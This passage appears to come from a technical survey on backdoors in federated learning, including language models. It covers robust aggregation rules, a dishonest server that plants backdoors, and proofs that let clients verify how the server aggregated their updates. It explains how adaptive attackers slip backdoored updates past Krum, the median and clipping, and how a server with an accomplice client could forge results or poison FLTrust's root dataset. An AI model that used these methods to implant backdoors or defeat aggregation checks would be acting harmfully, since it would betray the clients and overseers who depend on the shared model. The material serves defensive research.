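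The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 48, the user picks a random number, such as 81, and uses the program to compute 37 + 81, which is 18, and 48 − 81, which is 67, and then 18 + 67, which is 85. The user never asked for 37 + 48, so a wrong answer stored for that pair doesn't affect the result. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions makes an error very unlikely.

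This assumes that the wrong answers are random. An attacker could corrupt every pair that adds up to 85, which is only 1% of all pairs, and the last step would always fail. The constructions for machine-learning models have to withstand errors that an attacker chooses deliberately.

One of them applies when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. For an input $x^*$, the client queries the model at two random points on a straight line through $x^*$, then extrapolates from the two outputs back to $x^*$. If the model gives 9 at distance 2 from $x^*$ and 11 at distance 3 in the same direction, the estimate for $x^*$ is 5. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space, so a model that is accurate on average is probably right about both, wherever the attacker put the backdoor. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad result.

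The client needs no labelled data for this, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input features $n$. But extending a line magnifies small errors. The basic method needs a model that is accurate to $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs to give an answer within $\delta$ of the right one. With 100 features, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the client's answer. A refined version loses less accuracy if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

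Another construction produces an entire clean model for yes-or-no functions with a simple structure, such as shallow decision trees. The client queries the suspect model to find which combinations of features matter, then estimates how much each one matters from its own labelled data. Any accurate model would lead to the same list of combinations, so the attacker's choices don't affect the result.

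These guarantees hold for any suspect model with good average accuracy, which the client can measure. But the client must also know that the real relationship between inputs and answers is close to linear or has one of the other simple forms. Free-text medical advice has no known structure of this sort. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work for real systems.

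For language models, the available remedies are forms of further training, such as the 100 steps in Zhu and colleagues' test. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training and has improved backdoor removal when the trigger is unknown. Neither method is guaranteed to remove a backdoor. To be certain of removing the server's backdoor, a client can discard the shared model and train its own from scratch, but it then loses what the other clients' data contributed.

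## Robust aggregation, whose guarantees need an honest server

Clients have no test that can rule out a backdoor, so it makes sense to look for protection earlier, when the server combines the updates. Most research on defences has concentrated on this step. Robust aggregation replaces the weighted mean with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. Several of these rules have proven guarantees against malicious clients, but the guarantees hold only if the server applies the rule.

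### Five rules and one parameter

The plain mean offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one malicious client who knows the other updates can make any weighted sum of the updates equal any value by sending whatever makes up the difference. "Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything. Model replacement is a practical form of the attack they describe.

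Suppose five clients send these changes to one parameter: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 9.0. The last client is malicious. The mean is 2.6, more than twice what any honest client sent.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, here 1.0. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping 9.0 and 0.9 leaves three values that average about 1.03. The malicious client still has a little influence, since sending −9.0 would have lowered the average to about 0.97, but nothing it sends can move the average outside the range from about 0.97 to 1.03.

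Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one client's entire update. If there are $n$ clients and at most $f$ of them are malicious, the server gives each update $u_i$ a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \|u_i - u_j\|^2$$

Krum then keeps the update with the lowest score. With five clients and one attacker, the sum covers the two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the update of 9.0 scores about 126, so Krum picks 1.0. If the score included all distances instead of only those to near neighbours, some attackers could send extreme values to shift the centre of the group, and an accomplice could place its update at the new centre and be selected. Many practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum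 is robust.

Clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a limit $M$:

$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{u_i}{\max(1,\ \|u_i\|/M)}$$

With a limit of 2, the 9.0 becomes 2.0 and the mean is 1.2. The server can also add random noise to weaken what remains of an attack. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) adds just enough noise to do this in experiments, which is much less than a privacy guarantee would need.

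The last rule, FLTrust, gives the server an opinion of its own. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and compute its own update $u_0$ from it. The server compares the direction of each client's update with $u_0$ and combines them as follows:

$$u = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, \frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\, u_i}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad s_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(u_i, u_0)\big)$$

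An update that points away from the server's update $u_0$ gets a trust score $s_i$ of zero, and every other update is stretched or shrunk to the length of $u_0$. If the server's own value in the example is 1.0, the 9.0 shrinks to 1.0 and the result is also 1.0. The combined update therefore cannot be longer than $u_0$ or point away from it.

### What the proofs require

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean. They assume that all clients draw their data from the same source, $N$ examples each, and that a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ clients may send anything, with full knowledge of the system. If the error has a single well-defined minimum, training with the trimmed mean ends within a distance of roughly

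$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

from the best parameters, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more clients join. The first is the damage that malicious clients can do, and it doesn't shrink. With 400 examples per client, 100 clients and 10% of them malicious, both terms are 0.005. With 10,000 clients, the second falls to 0.0005 while the first stays the same. Yin and colleagues also proved that no other rule can improve on how this error depends on $\alpha$, $n$ and $N$.

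The trimmed mean has to drop at least a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end, so someone must estimate $\alpha$ in advance, and $\alpha$ must be below one half. The median needs no estimate but has an additional error of about $1/N$. For neural networks, whose error has many minima, the theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point where the slope of the error is small.

In a test with handwritten digits on 40 machines, 5% of which had wrong labels, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging. It was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. However, the attack targeted general accuracy and did not plant a backdoor.

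The number of parameters, $d$, is a serious problem for the theory. The condition for the median includes

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(\cdots)}{n(1-\alpha)}} + \dots \;<\; \frac{1}{2}$$

which requires more than four clients per parameter, even before the logarithm. A small image classifier can have ten million parameters, while the experiments below have ten to a hundred clients per round. The trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to $d$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds that under weaker assumptions about honest updates, the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, a factor of about 3,000 for ten million parameters.

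Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so slightly fewer than half of the clients may be malicious. It also requires honest updates to be close together. If $g$ is the true gradient and honest updates typically lie a distance $r$ from it, the proof needs

$$\eta(n,f)\, r < \|g\|$$

where $\eta$ depends on the number of clients and attackers. From Blanchard and colleagues' formula, $\eta$ is about 6.5 for 20 clients with one attacker and about 28 with eight. In the second case, honest updates may stray from the true gradient by less than a twenty-eighth of its length. Larger batches bring them closer together, but as training converges $g$ approaches zero, and the condition eventually fails, at the stage when model replacement works best.

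*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound for a slightly modified Krum that doesn't need identical data. The squared distance between the chosen update and the honest mean is at most

$$6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the average squared distance of honest updates from their own mean. With eight attackers among 20 clients, the factor is 18, so the result can be about four times as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update. The more the honest clients differ, the more room an attacker has.

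| Rule | Result for the five values | Malicious clients allowed | What honest updates have to be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | None | – |
| Median | 1.0 | Less than half, by a margin | From the same distribution, without strong skew |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | At most the share dropped at each end | From the same distribution, with few extreme values |
| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than $n/2 - 1$ | Close together relative to the true gradient |
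| Clipping at 2 | 1.2 | No fixed limit; $f$ attackers contribute at most $fM/n$ to the mean | Mostly shorter than the limit |
| FLTrust | 1.0 | No fixed limit; Cao and colleagues tested up to 60% | Similar in direction to the server's own update |

### A server that reports another number

The theorem for the trimmed mean applies only if the server receives the five values and outputs 1.03. If it outputs 7.0 instead, the clients can't tell, because each knows only its own value. A server planting a backdoor would choose a less conspicuous number, perhaps 1.05 here, and make equally small changes elsewhere. Even a client that had seen several of the other values would find 1.05 plausible. The server could also follow the rule throughout training and alter only the final model, as Zhu and colleagues' server did.

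Researchers usually mention the assumption of an honest server only in passing. Blanchard and colleagues put it in a footnote, where they call the server reliable and suggest running copies of it on several machines to avoid a single point of failure. Cao and colleagues specify that the attacker does not compromise the server. Nine years after Krum, *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) still assumes that all clients trust the server. The assumption is not a mistake, because these papers address a different threat. But an operator that advertises Krum or FLTrust has given clients no protection against itself.

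FLTrust requires more trust in the server than the other rules do. The median depends only on the clients' updates, so anyone who had all of them could check the server's arithmetic. FLTrust's result also depends on a root dataset that the server chose and a model that it trained. A server that put triggered pictures into the root dataset could carry out every later step correctly and still favour updates that contain the backdoor.

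The server would need an accomplice for this, because the formula averages only the clients' updates, and honest clients have no backdoor to contribute. One simulated client would be enough. Its update would match the poisoned $u_0$ almost perfectly and receive a score near 1. Honest updates could score much lower, because in a model with millions of parameters they may point in quite different directions. Checking the calculation would reveal no error, so clients would have to inspect the root dataset itself.

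### How the rules fare against backdoors from clients

Even with an honest server, these rules had mixed early results against malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2018 that clipping and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without harming the model. On a collection of tweets, the success rate was still 43% with clipping and 35% with added noise.

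#### The BackFed benchmark

Research groups had tested their defences under very different conditions, so Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, ran many of them under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they simulated 100 clients with unequal mixtures of classes. The attacker controlled ten of the 100, and ten clients took part in each round. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds. The table shows the average success rate over the last 30 rounds for two kinds of trigger. The last column is for a separate attack in which the malicious clients took part in only one round, with scaled-up updates.

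| Rule | Fixed pixel pattern | Optimised trigger | One round, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 100% | 0.0% |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the one-round attack with scaled-up updates, the kind of attack they suit best. When clients poisoned their data over many rounds and sent updates of normal size, the median made no difference and the trimmed mean made things worse. Krum stopped this slower attack when the backdoor trigger was a pixel pattern, but in the one-round attack it often chose a malicious update because the scaled-up updates lay close to each other.

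The optimised-trigger column overstates how badly the defences fail. The attacker designs this trigger to resemble features of the target class, and Dao and colleagues saw success rates of up to 60% before any poisoning began. Part of the measured success therefore comes from images that the model would misclassify even without a backdoor, which no aggregation rule can prevent.

The median failed even though nearly every round had the honest majority that the theorem requires. With ten attackers among 100 clients and ten clients chosen at random each round, attackers make up half or more of those chosen less than once in a thousand rounds. But the experiment violated other conditions of the theorem, since the honest clients had different data and the model had far more parameters than there were clients.

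More importantly, the theorem is about error on ordinary data, so even a perfect guarantee of low average error wouldn't rule out a backdoor. The theorem is therefore consistent with the experiment, but it is easy to mistake for a guarantee against backdoors.

#### Attackers who adapt to the rule

Robust rules are designed to catch updates that differ from the rest, so an attacker can try to make malicious updates blend in. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, move each malicious update towards an honest one until its distance from every honest update is no more than the largest distance between any two honest updates. A rule that rejected the malicious update for its distance would then have to reject honest ones too.

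McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, designed an attack for a client that doesn't know the rule and sees only the shared model. The client trains six reference models, three of them with the backdoor, and a classifier that learns to tell the two kinds apart from their outputs. In every round, it uses this classifier to estimate how far the shared model has absorbed the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\bar v$ as the average over recent rounds, it trains its next update to minimise

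$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + (1 - \bar v)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distance}}$$

where the second term measures the distance from the previous shared model. If the server has been rejecting its updates, $\bar v$ is low and the client imitates the shared model more closely. Once the backdoor gets through, the client pushes harder.

With one malicious client among ten, all with the same mixture of CIFAR-10 classes, this raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 100% against Krum, from 1% to 83% against Multi-Krum, and from 18% to 29% against the median. Without any adaptation, the attack succeeded 51% of the time against plain averaging, so Krum ended up worse than no defence. Krum adopts a single client's update, so a malicious client whose update is selected determines the entire change to the model. Even when Krum worked, clean accuracy was 48%, compared with 62% for plain averaging.

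These figures somewhat favour the attacker, because McGaughey and colleagues tried three measures of distance and reported the most successful one for each rule. Against Krum, the attack stayed at 2% with cosine similarity but reached 100% with each of the other two measures, so an attacker who couldn't see the rule would still have had a good chance of succeeding.

#### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer an explanation for these failures. They classify a backdoor by $\delta$, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Robust rules and filters catch attacks with a large $\delta$, but they have to accept small deviations for the model to learn. Defences that remove backdoors afterwards, such as further training on clean data, work when $\delta$ is small, because a weakly planted backdoor is easy to overwrite.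 An attacker who faces only one kind of defence can therefore choose a $\delta$ which that defence doesn't cover.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and an attacker who sees all honest updates before sending its own. Against Krum, the attacker mixes its update with the honest mean,

$$u' = a\,u_{\text{malicious}} + (1-a)\,u_{\text{honest}}$$

and searches for the largest $a$ at which Krum still selects $u'$. One client was enough for a success rate of 97%. Against clipping, one client that made its update exactly as long as the limit reached 90%.

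The attackers needed two clients to defeat median of means, a rule that averages clients' updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages. The rule limits how far they can shift any one parameter, but they shift all of them in a harmful direction. If each of ten million parameters moves by 0.001, the model moves a Euclidean distance of about 3.2.

Fenaux and colleagues then combined both kinds of defence by having the server filter the updates and then train the model further on 2,000 clean pictures. With eight of the 20 clients malicious, the attack's success rate fell to 27% with Krum and to 14% and 36% with two other filters. Clean accuracy with Krum was 76%, about four points lower than with Krum alone under the same attack. The combination with clipping failed against four malicious clients, and the one with median of means failed against two.

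The successful combinations may be weaker than they look, because an attack designed for the combination might do better than the ones tested. Fenaux and colleagues reused their existing attacks, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the filter plus clean training. That argument justifies reusing the attacks only if they are optimal against the filter, which Fenaux and colleagues did not prove.

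This defence also gives the server more power because it has the server train the averaged model further on its own data, the same step Zhu and colleagues' server used to plant its backdoor.

#### Attacks under realistic conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that many studies assume conditions too favourable to malicious clients. Some attacks need at least four malicious clients in every round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. The chance that a particular client is picked for five given consecutive rounds is one in 100,000.

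Chen and colleagues repeated six backdoor attacks with random client selection, between 1% and 10% malicious clients, and no scaling of updates. Clients also had different data, computing power and connections. Under these conditions, attacks that had looked uniformly strong became unstable. On a dataset of shopping records, one attack worked well at only one proportion of malicious clients, and at that proportion the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news. The experiments used only plain averaging, so they show how dangerous the attacks are but not how much the robust rules help.

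Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with the adaptive attacks. Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker with more information than a real client would have, because a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand weaker ones. A phone that the server rarely selects is a much smaller threat. The limits that Chen and colleagues describe do not restrain a dishonest server.

### Filters need what secure aggregation hides

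The server needs each client's update to calculate a median, a Krum score or a trust score, but ordinary secure aggregation gives it only the sum. In the example with five clients, that sum would be 13.0. Four values near 1 and one of 9 would give this total, but so would five values of 2.6, so the server could not determine which value to drop. Dao and colleagues therefore assume a server that can read each update.

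An operator who wants both robust aggregation and secure aggregation has to change one of them. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer Krum or the related rule Bulyan. Two of these, IBM's platform and Flower, also support secure aggregation, but an operator can't necessarily apply both features to the same updates.

Clipping is the easiest rule to combine with hidden updates because it applies to each update separately. Honest clients can clip their own updates before masking them. To stop dishonest clients from skipping this step, systems such as RoFL (2023) require each client to prove that its hidden update is within the clipping limit.

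The client sends a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes a number without revealing it. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof that the number lies in the permitted range. If the limit is 2, a client with an update of 1.0 can prove that its number is between −2 and 2, and the server learns nothing more. A client with an update of 9.0 can't produce a valid proof.

The system must also prevent a client from proving something about one number and sending another. The commitments in these systems can be combined, so commitments to 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 together form a commitment to 3.0. The server checks that this matches the total from secure aggregation. To limit the length of a whole update, the client proves a bound on the sum of its squared values.

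Proofs for millions of parameters take a lot of computation, and later systems check updates differently. In EIFFeL (2022), each client splits its update into shares and distributes them among the other clients, who together check the update without seeing it. They can test for properties other than length, but enough of them must be honest. RiseFL (2023) multiplies the update by a modest number of random vectors and checks the size of the results. A long update almost always produces large results, so the client can prove a bound on its length without a separate proof for every parameter.

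Enforcing an aggregation rule adds only as much security as the rule itself provides. Fenaux and colleagues mention that zero-knowledge proofs make clipping attractive for secure aggregation, but they also defeated clipping with one client whose update was exactly as long as the limit, so that client could have supplied a valid proof. The median and Krum are harder to combine with such proofs because they compare clients with each other, and a client can't prove how its update compares with updates it hasn't seen. Several servers can compute these rules jointly on hidden values if they don't collude.

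RoFL, EIFFeL and RiseFL protect the model against dishonest clients by requiring each client to prove that its update is acceptable. Clients still receive the next model without any proof of how the server produced it.

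## Cryptographic proofs that the server aggregated correctly

Verifiable aggregation requires the server to prove that its output is the correct combination of the clients' updates, and a client rejects the model if the check fails. Researchers began with plain sums, which are fairly easy to check. By 2026, their schemes also let a server prove that it had applied a filter against suspicious updates.

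In their survey *SoK*, Korneev and Ramon (2024) list three ways a server can falsify a sum: it can leave out an update, replace one, or add one of its own. Fine-tuning the finished average, as Zhu and colleagues' server did, also falsifies the result, because the output no longer equals the average of the clients' updates.

### Checks on a plain sum

Two early protocols, VerifyNet and VeriFL, use a homomorphic hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, allows the hash of a sum to be computed from the hashes of its parts. The clients combine the hashes of their updates and compare the result with the hash of what the server returned.

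VerifyNet makes each client send five extra values with its update. VeriFL saves work by checking a random combination of the server's results from several rounds at once. If any result is false, the combination is almost certainly false too. Clients may train on a bad model for several rounds before the check, but for a backdoor this delay matters little, as long as they check before installing the final model.

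VERSA has much lower overhead, but its clients have to share a secret. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 9 and all know the secret numbers 7 and 4. Each client sends its value and a second number, 7 times the value plus 4, with both masked so the server can't read them. The second numbers are 25, 39 and 67. The server returns the sum of the values, 17, and the sum of the second numbers, 131, and the clients check that 7 × 17 + 3 × 4 = 131. To pass off 18 as the first sum, the server would have to return 138 as the second, which it can't work out without knowing the 7. If a single client leaks the secret, the server can forge any result. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) reports that VERSA has known flaws and that other researchers have broken a related protocol called VOSA.

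*VFL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) embeds the check in the data. Each client draws a curve through its own numbers and one extra secret value. If the server aggregated correctly, the sum of all the curves passes through the known total of the secret values. The scheme needs another trusted party to hand out those values, and it assumes that clients upload correct numbers.

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes a way to check aggregation without cryptography. A client trains a harmless backdoor into its own update, for example one that makes the model label pictures with a red square as birds. If the next shared model doesn't label such pictures as birds, the client concludes that the server left out or altered its update. However, a server that included every update and then added its own backdoor would pass this check.

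### A test that depends on the server's answer

*EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a protocol that checks a sum without a shared secret. The protocol also masks the numbers, as in secure aggregation, but the check is easier to follow without the masks.

Two clients hold the updates (1, 2) and (3, 1). The correct sum is (4, 3), but the server returns (5, 3). Each client seeds a random number generator with a hash of the returned vector to produce a test vector, say (7, 2), so clients that received the same answer get the same test vector. Each client then takes the inner product of the test vector and its own update, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The first client gets 7 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 and the second gets 7 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 23. They sign these numbers and exchange them through the server. The total is 34, but the server's vector gives 7 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 41, so the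 clients reject it.

An honest answer always passes, because for any test vector $V$

$$V \cdot (g_1 + g_2) = V \cdot g_1 + V \cdot g_2$$

If the server knew in advance that the test vector would be (7, 2), it could cheat by returning (6, −4), which also gives 34, so earlier protocols had to keep such vectors secret. EIFL computes the test vector by hashing the server's answer, so the vector doesn't exist until the server has chosen an answer, and a different answer leads to a different vector. If the server returned (6, −4), the hash might produce (3, 8). The clients' products would then be 19 and 17, which add up to 36, while the returned vector would give −14, so the check would fail. The server can compute the test vector too, so clients have nothing to leak.

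The server can still try false answers on its own machine until one passes. Liao and colleagues seem too optimistic about this attack. They treat it as a search through all possible vectors, which would be hopeless for any real model, but the server needs only one false answer that passes, and the chance of passing depends on the size of the numbers that the clients compare, not on how many parameters the model has. If those numbers were 32 bits long, roughly four billion attempts would be enough, which is feasible. With 128-bit numbers the search is hopeless, so the idea is sound as long as whoever implements it chooses large enough numbers.

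EIFL has two further advantages against a server trying to plant a backdoor. If the server sends different answers to different clients, the clients derive different test vectors and the totals don't match. The server also never sees the new model, because it adds up masked updates and the clients remove the masks themselves.

The check adds little time or data. In a test with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, it took each client about 0.17 seconds out of nearly nine and used under eight kilobytes of data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.2%, compared with 79.0% for ordinary federated averaging. The difference is mainly due to the protocol rounding parameters to 16 bits.

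### Why commitments can be added

The inner-product check works because a sum is linear. To check a rule that compares updates or drops some of them, the clients need commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, the same tools RoFL uses to check updates.

The protocols below use Pedersen commitments. To commit to a number $m$, a client picks a random number $r$ and computes

$$C(m, r) = g^m h^r$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size. Multiplying two commitments adds the exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum:

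$$C(m_1, r_1) \cdot C(m_2, r_2) = g^{m_1 + m_2}\, h^{r_1 + r_2} = C(m_1 + m_2,\; r_1 + r_2)$$

In a small example, $g = 2$, $h = 3$, and each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. A client that commits to 3 with the random number 4 gets 8 × 81 = 648, which leaves 4. Another commits to 5 with the random number 2 and gets 32 × 9 = 288, which leaves 12. The product of the two commitments is 48, which leaves 2. A commitment to the sum of the values, 8, with the sum of the random numbers, 6, also leaves 2. Anyone can multiply the commitments without learning the 3 or the 5.

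An observer learns nothing about the 3 from the commitment 4, because any other value would also give 4 with a suitable random number. The client can't later claim to have committed to another value unless it can find the exponent that turns $g$ into $h$. Finding this exponent is easy with numbers this small, but infeasible for today's computers at the sizes used in practice.

### zkFL

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combines such commitments with Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. Each client commits to every parameter of its update, signs the commitments, and sends them to the server with the update and the random numbers. The server adds up the updates and proves that they match the commitments, that the sum is correct, and that the signatures are valid. It can't produce a valid proof if it leaves out, replaces or adds an update.

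In a second version, the clients leave checking the proof to the operators of a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. The operators then add a hash of the committed result to the record. Clients only have to look up the hash once the entry is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, the server needed about 55 minutes to produce one proof, and checking it took about half as long. The protocol also roughly tripled the data each client sent. This is a lot of overhead for checking a sum, since clients could check it themselves by multiplying the commitments if the server published the total of the random numbers. General-purpose proofs are more useful for complicated aggregation rules.

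Korneev and Ramon warn that in some protocols the server can reuse a value that a client signed in an earlier round. Clients in zkFL sign their commitments, but Wang and colleagues don't mention a round number, so an implementation should include one.

### Proving a filter and an average

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, designed a protocol in which the server proves that it filtered the updates correctly as well as that it averaged them correctly. Suppose three clients have the updates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1), each of length 1. A round then works as follows:

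1. Each client scales its update to length 1 and commits to every parameter and to the original length. It signs the commitments together with the session and round number, and posts them on an append-only public record, where nobody can change or delete them. It also sends the numbers themselves to the server.
2. After a deadline, the inputs for the round are final. The server adds the scaled updates to get a reference, here (1.8, −0.4). Anyone can compute the commitment to this reference from the posted commitments.
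3. The server measures how closely each update points in the direction of the reference. The cosine similarities are 0.98, 0.65 and 0.22. It proves that it computed the underlying products correctly.
4. It compares each similarity with a public threshold, say 0.5. For each client it commits to a 1 if it accepts the update and a 0 if it rejects it, and proves that this digit is right without revealing it.
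5. It multiplies each update by its digit and its original length, adds the results, and divides by the number of accepted updates. It proves these steps and reveals only the average, (0.9, 0.3).

The verifier takes the list of inputs from the public record, so the proof fails if the server left out a posted update.

Proving square roots and divisions takes a lot of computation, so the server compares squares. The second client's product with the reference is 1.2, and the squared length of the reference is 3.4. Since 1.2² = 1.44 is more than 0.5² × 3.4 = 0.85, the server accepts the update. The third client's product is 0.4, and its square, 0.16, is below 0.85, so the server rejects the update. The server must also prove that the product isn't negative, because squaring hides the sign. The median requires sorting and Krum requires comparing every pair of updates, and both are much harder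 to prove for a large model.

Clients can't find out whether the server rejected their updates, which deprives an attacker of useful feedback. The protection is incomplete, because McGaughey and colleagues' attacker adapted by watching only the shared model.

#### How well the filter works

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter on handwritten characters, tweets and an artificial dataset. They used 20 clients for the tweets and the artificial dataset and 30 for the characters, though an appendix gives 50. Between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.67 percentage points with the filter, compared with 2.82 with the median and 4.14 with Krum. It fell by only 1.82 points with an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, but proving that a server ran that filter correctly is impractical.

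The new filter's lead over the median is tiny and comes entirely from the handwritten characters, since the median lost less accuracy on the other two datasets. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that choosing a rule that is easy to prove need not reduce accuracy much.

The tests are less informative about backdoors, because none of the six attacks planted a trigger. In one, clients gave their examples random wrong labels, and the other five manipulated updates to make the model worse in general. A backdoor could also exploit the rule itself, which checks only the direction of each update and then restores its original length, so it doesn't limit a scaled-up update that points roughly the right way. At a threshold of 0.903, the value in the proof benchmarks, an update can deviate from the reference by 25 degrees, which allows a perpendicular component almost half as long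 as the component along the reference.

#### Time and storage

The researchers' prototype produced and checked proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. They also estimated the times for a faster cloud machine:

| Parameters | Clients | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.8 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
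| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

Even the larger of these models has less than a twentieth of ResNet50's parameters. Lesaignoux and colleagues argue that a few minutes or even hours per round may be acceptable for hospitals that spend months collecting scans.

The protocol lets the server read every update. The server could use the updates to reconstruct training data or to collect the words it needs for a more convincing backdoor. The public sees only commitments, whose contents would stay hidden even if someone later built a large quantum computer. Such a computer could help a server forge a result only if it existed during training.

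### When clients help the server cheat

Liao and colleagues assume that no client uploads wrong values to help the server, and they cite earlier work as having shown that verification is infeasible otherwise. Lesaignoux and colleagues allow an attacker to control both the server and up to half of the clients. These positions are compatible because the two protocols provide different guarantees.

In the EIFL example, the check caught the server's false answer, (5, 3), because the honest products, 11 and 23, total 34 rather than the 41 that answer requires. If the second client is an accomplice, it can report 30 instead of 23, as though its update had been (4, 1), which brings the total to 41. Zhou excludes such cases because colluding users can present a forged result as their own legitimate update. No calculation on the numbers alone can show that the client's training really produced (3,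 1). None of the central-server protocols whose aggregation checks Korneev and Ramon compare withstands this kind of collusion.

In EIFL, the accomplice reports its product after the server has answered, so it can choose whatever number makes the answer pass. A public record of signed inputs prevents this. If the accomplice has already posted a commitment to (3, 1), the server can only prove (4, 3). The accomplice could still post (4, 1) from the start, and a proof of (5, 3) would then be valid because (5, 3) is the correct sum of the posted inputs. Lesaignoux and colleagues guarantee that the result follows from the posted inputs by the agreed rule, but not that the inputs are honest. They rely on the filter to limit the damage from dishonest ones.

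A client colluding with the server can still exploit the order of events. The server can read each honest update as soon as it arrives, so the accomplice could wait until just before the deadline, learn the other updates from the server, and post an update that produces the desired result. This would let it choose the new model outright if the updates are simply summed, or the most harmful update that would still pass if they are filtered. A simple remedy would be for all clients to post their commitments before the deadline and send the server their updates only afterwards, but Lesaignoux and colleagues don't specify this order.

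An optional extension deals with another form of collusion. In the basic protocol, only the server checks that each scaled update has length 1. If the server let an accomplice submit a much longer update, that update would pull the reference towards itself and pass the similarity test. In the extension, clients prove the length themselves. For a million parameters and 100 clients, each client would need about two and a half minutes for this proof, and the total time to check a round would roughly triple, to over four minutes.

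### The cost for a billion parameters

Nobody in this line of work has tested a model with a billion parameters, so the figures here are rough extrapolations from published timings. In Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol with 100 clients, the time to check a round grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Checking takes 86 seconds for a million parameters, so it would take about 24 hours for a billion, and proving would take up to 41 hours. With zkFL, proving a round at that size would take about 39 hours and checking it about half that. For the eight-billion-parameter models that Zhu and colleagues attacked, zkFL's proof would take about 13 days per round.

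Storage is just as much of a problem. Both protocols need a commitment for every parameter, and a typical commitment takes about 32 bytes. For a billion parameters, that is 32 gigabytes per client per round, or 3.2 terabytes per round for 100 clients.

EIFL's check would take each client about 15 minutes, judging by how its timings grow with model size. Adding and removing the masks would take most of a day in the same single-threaded prototype, but secure aggregation requires most of that work anyway, and faster software would shorten the time considerably.

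| Protocol | What clients can check | What the server sees | Estimated time to check a round, one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (zkFL) | The sum | All updates and the new model | 19 hours |
| Liao and colleagues (EIFL) | The sum | Only masked values | A quarter of an hour, without the masks |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | The filter and the average | All updates and the new model | 24 hours |

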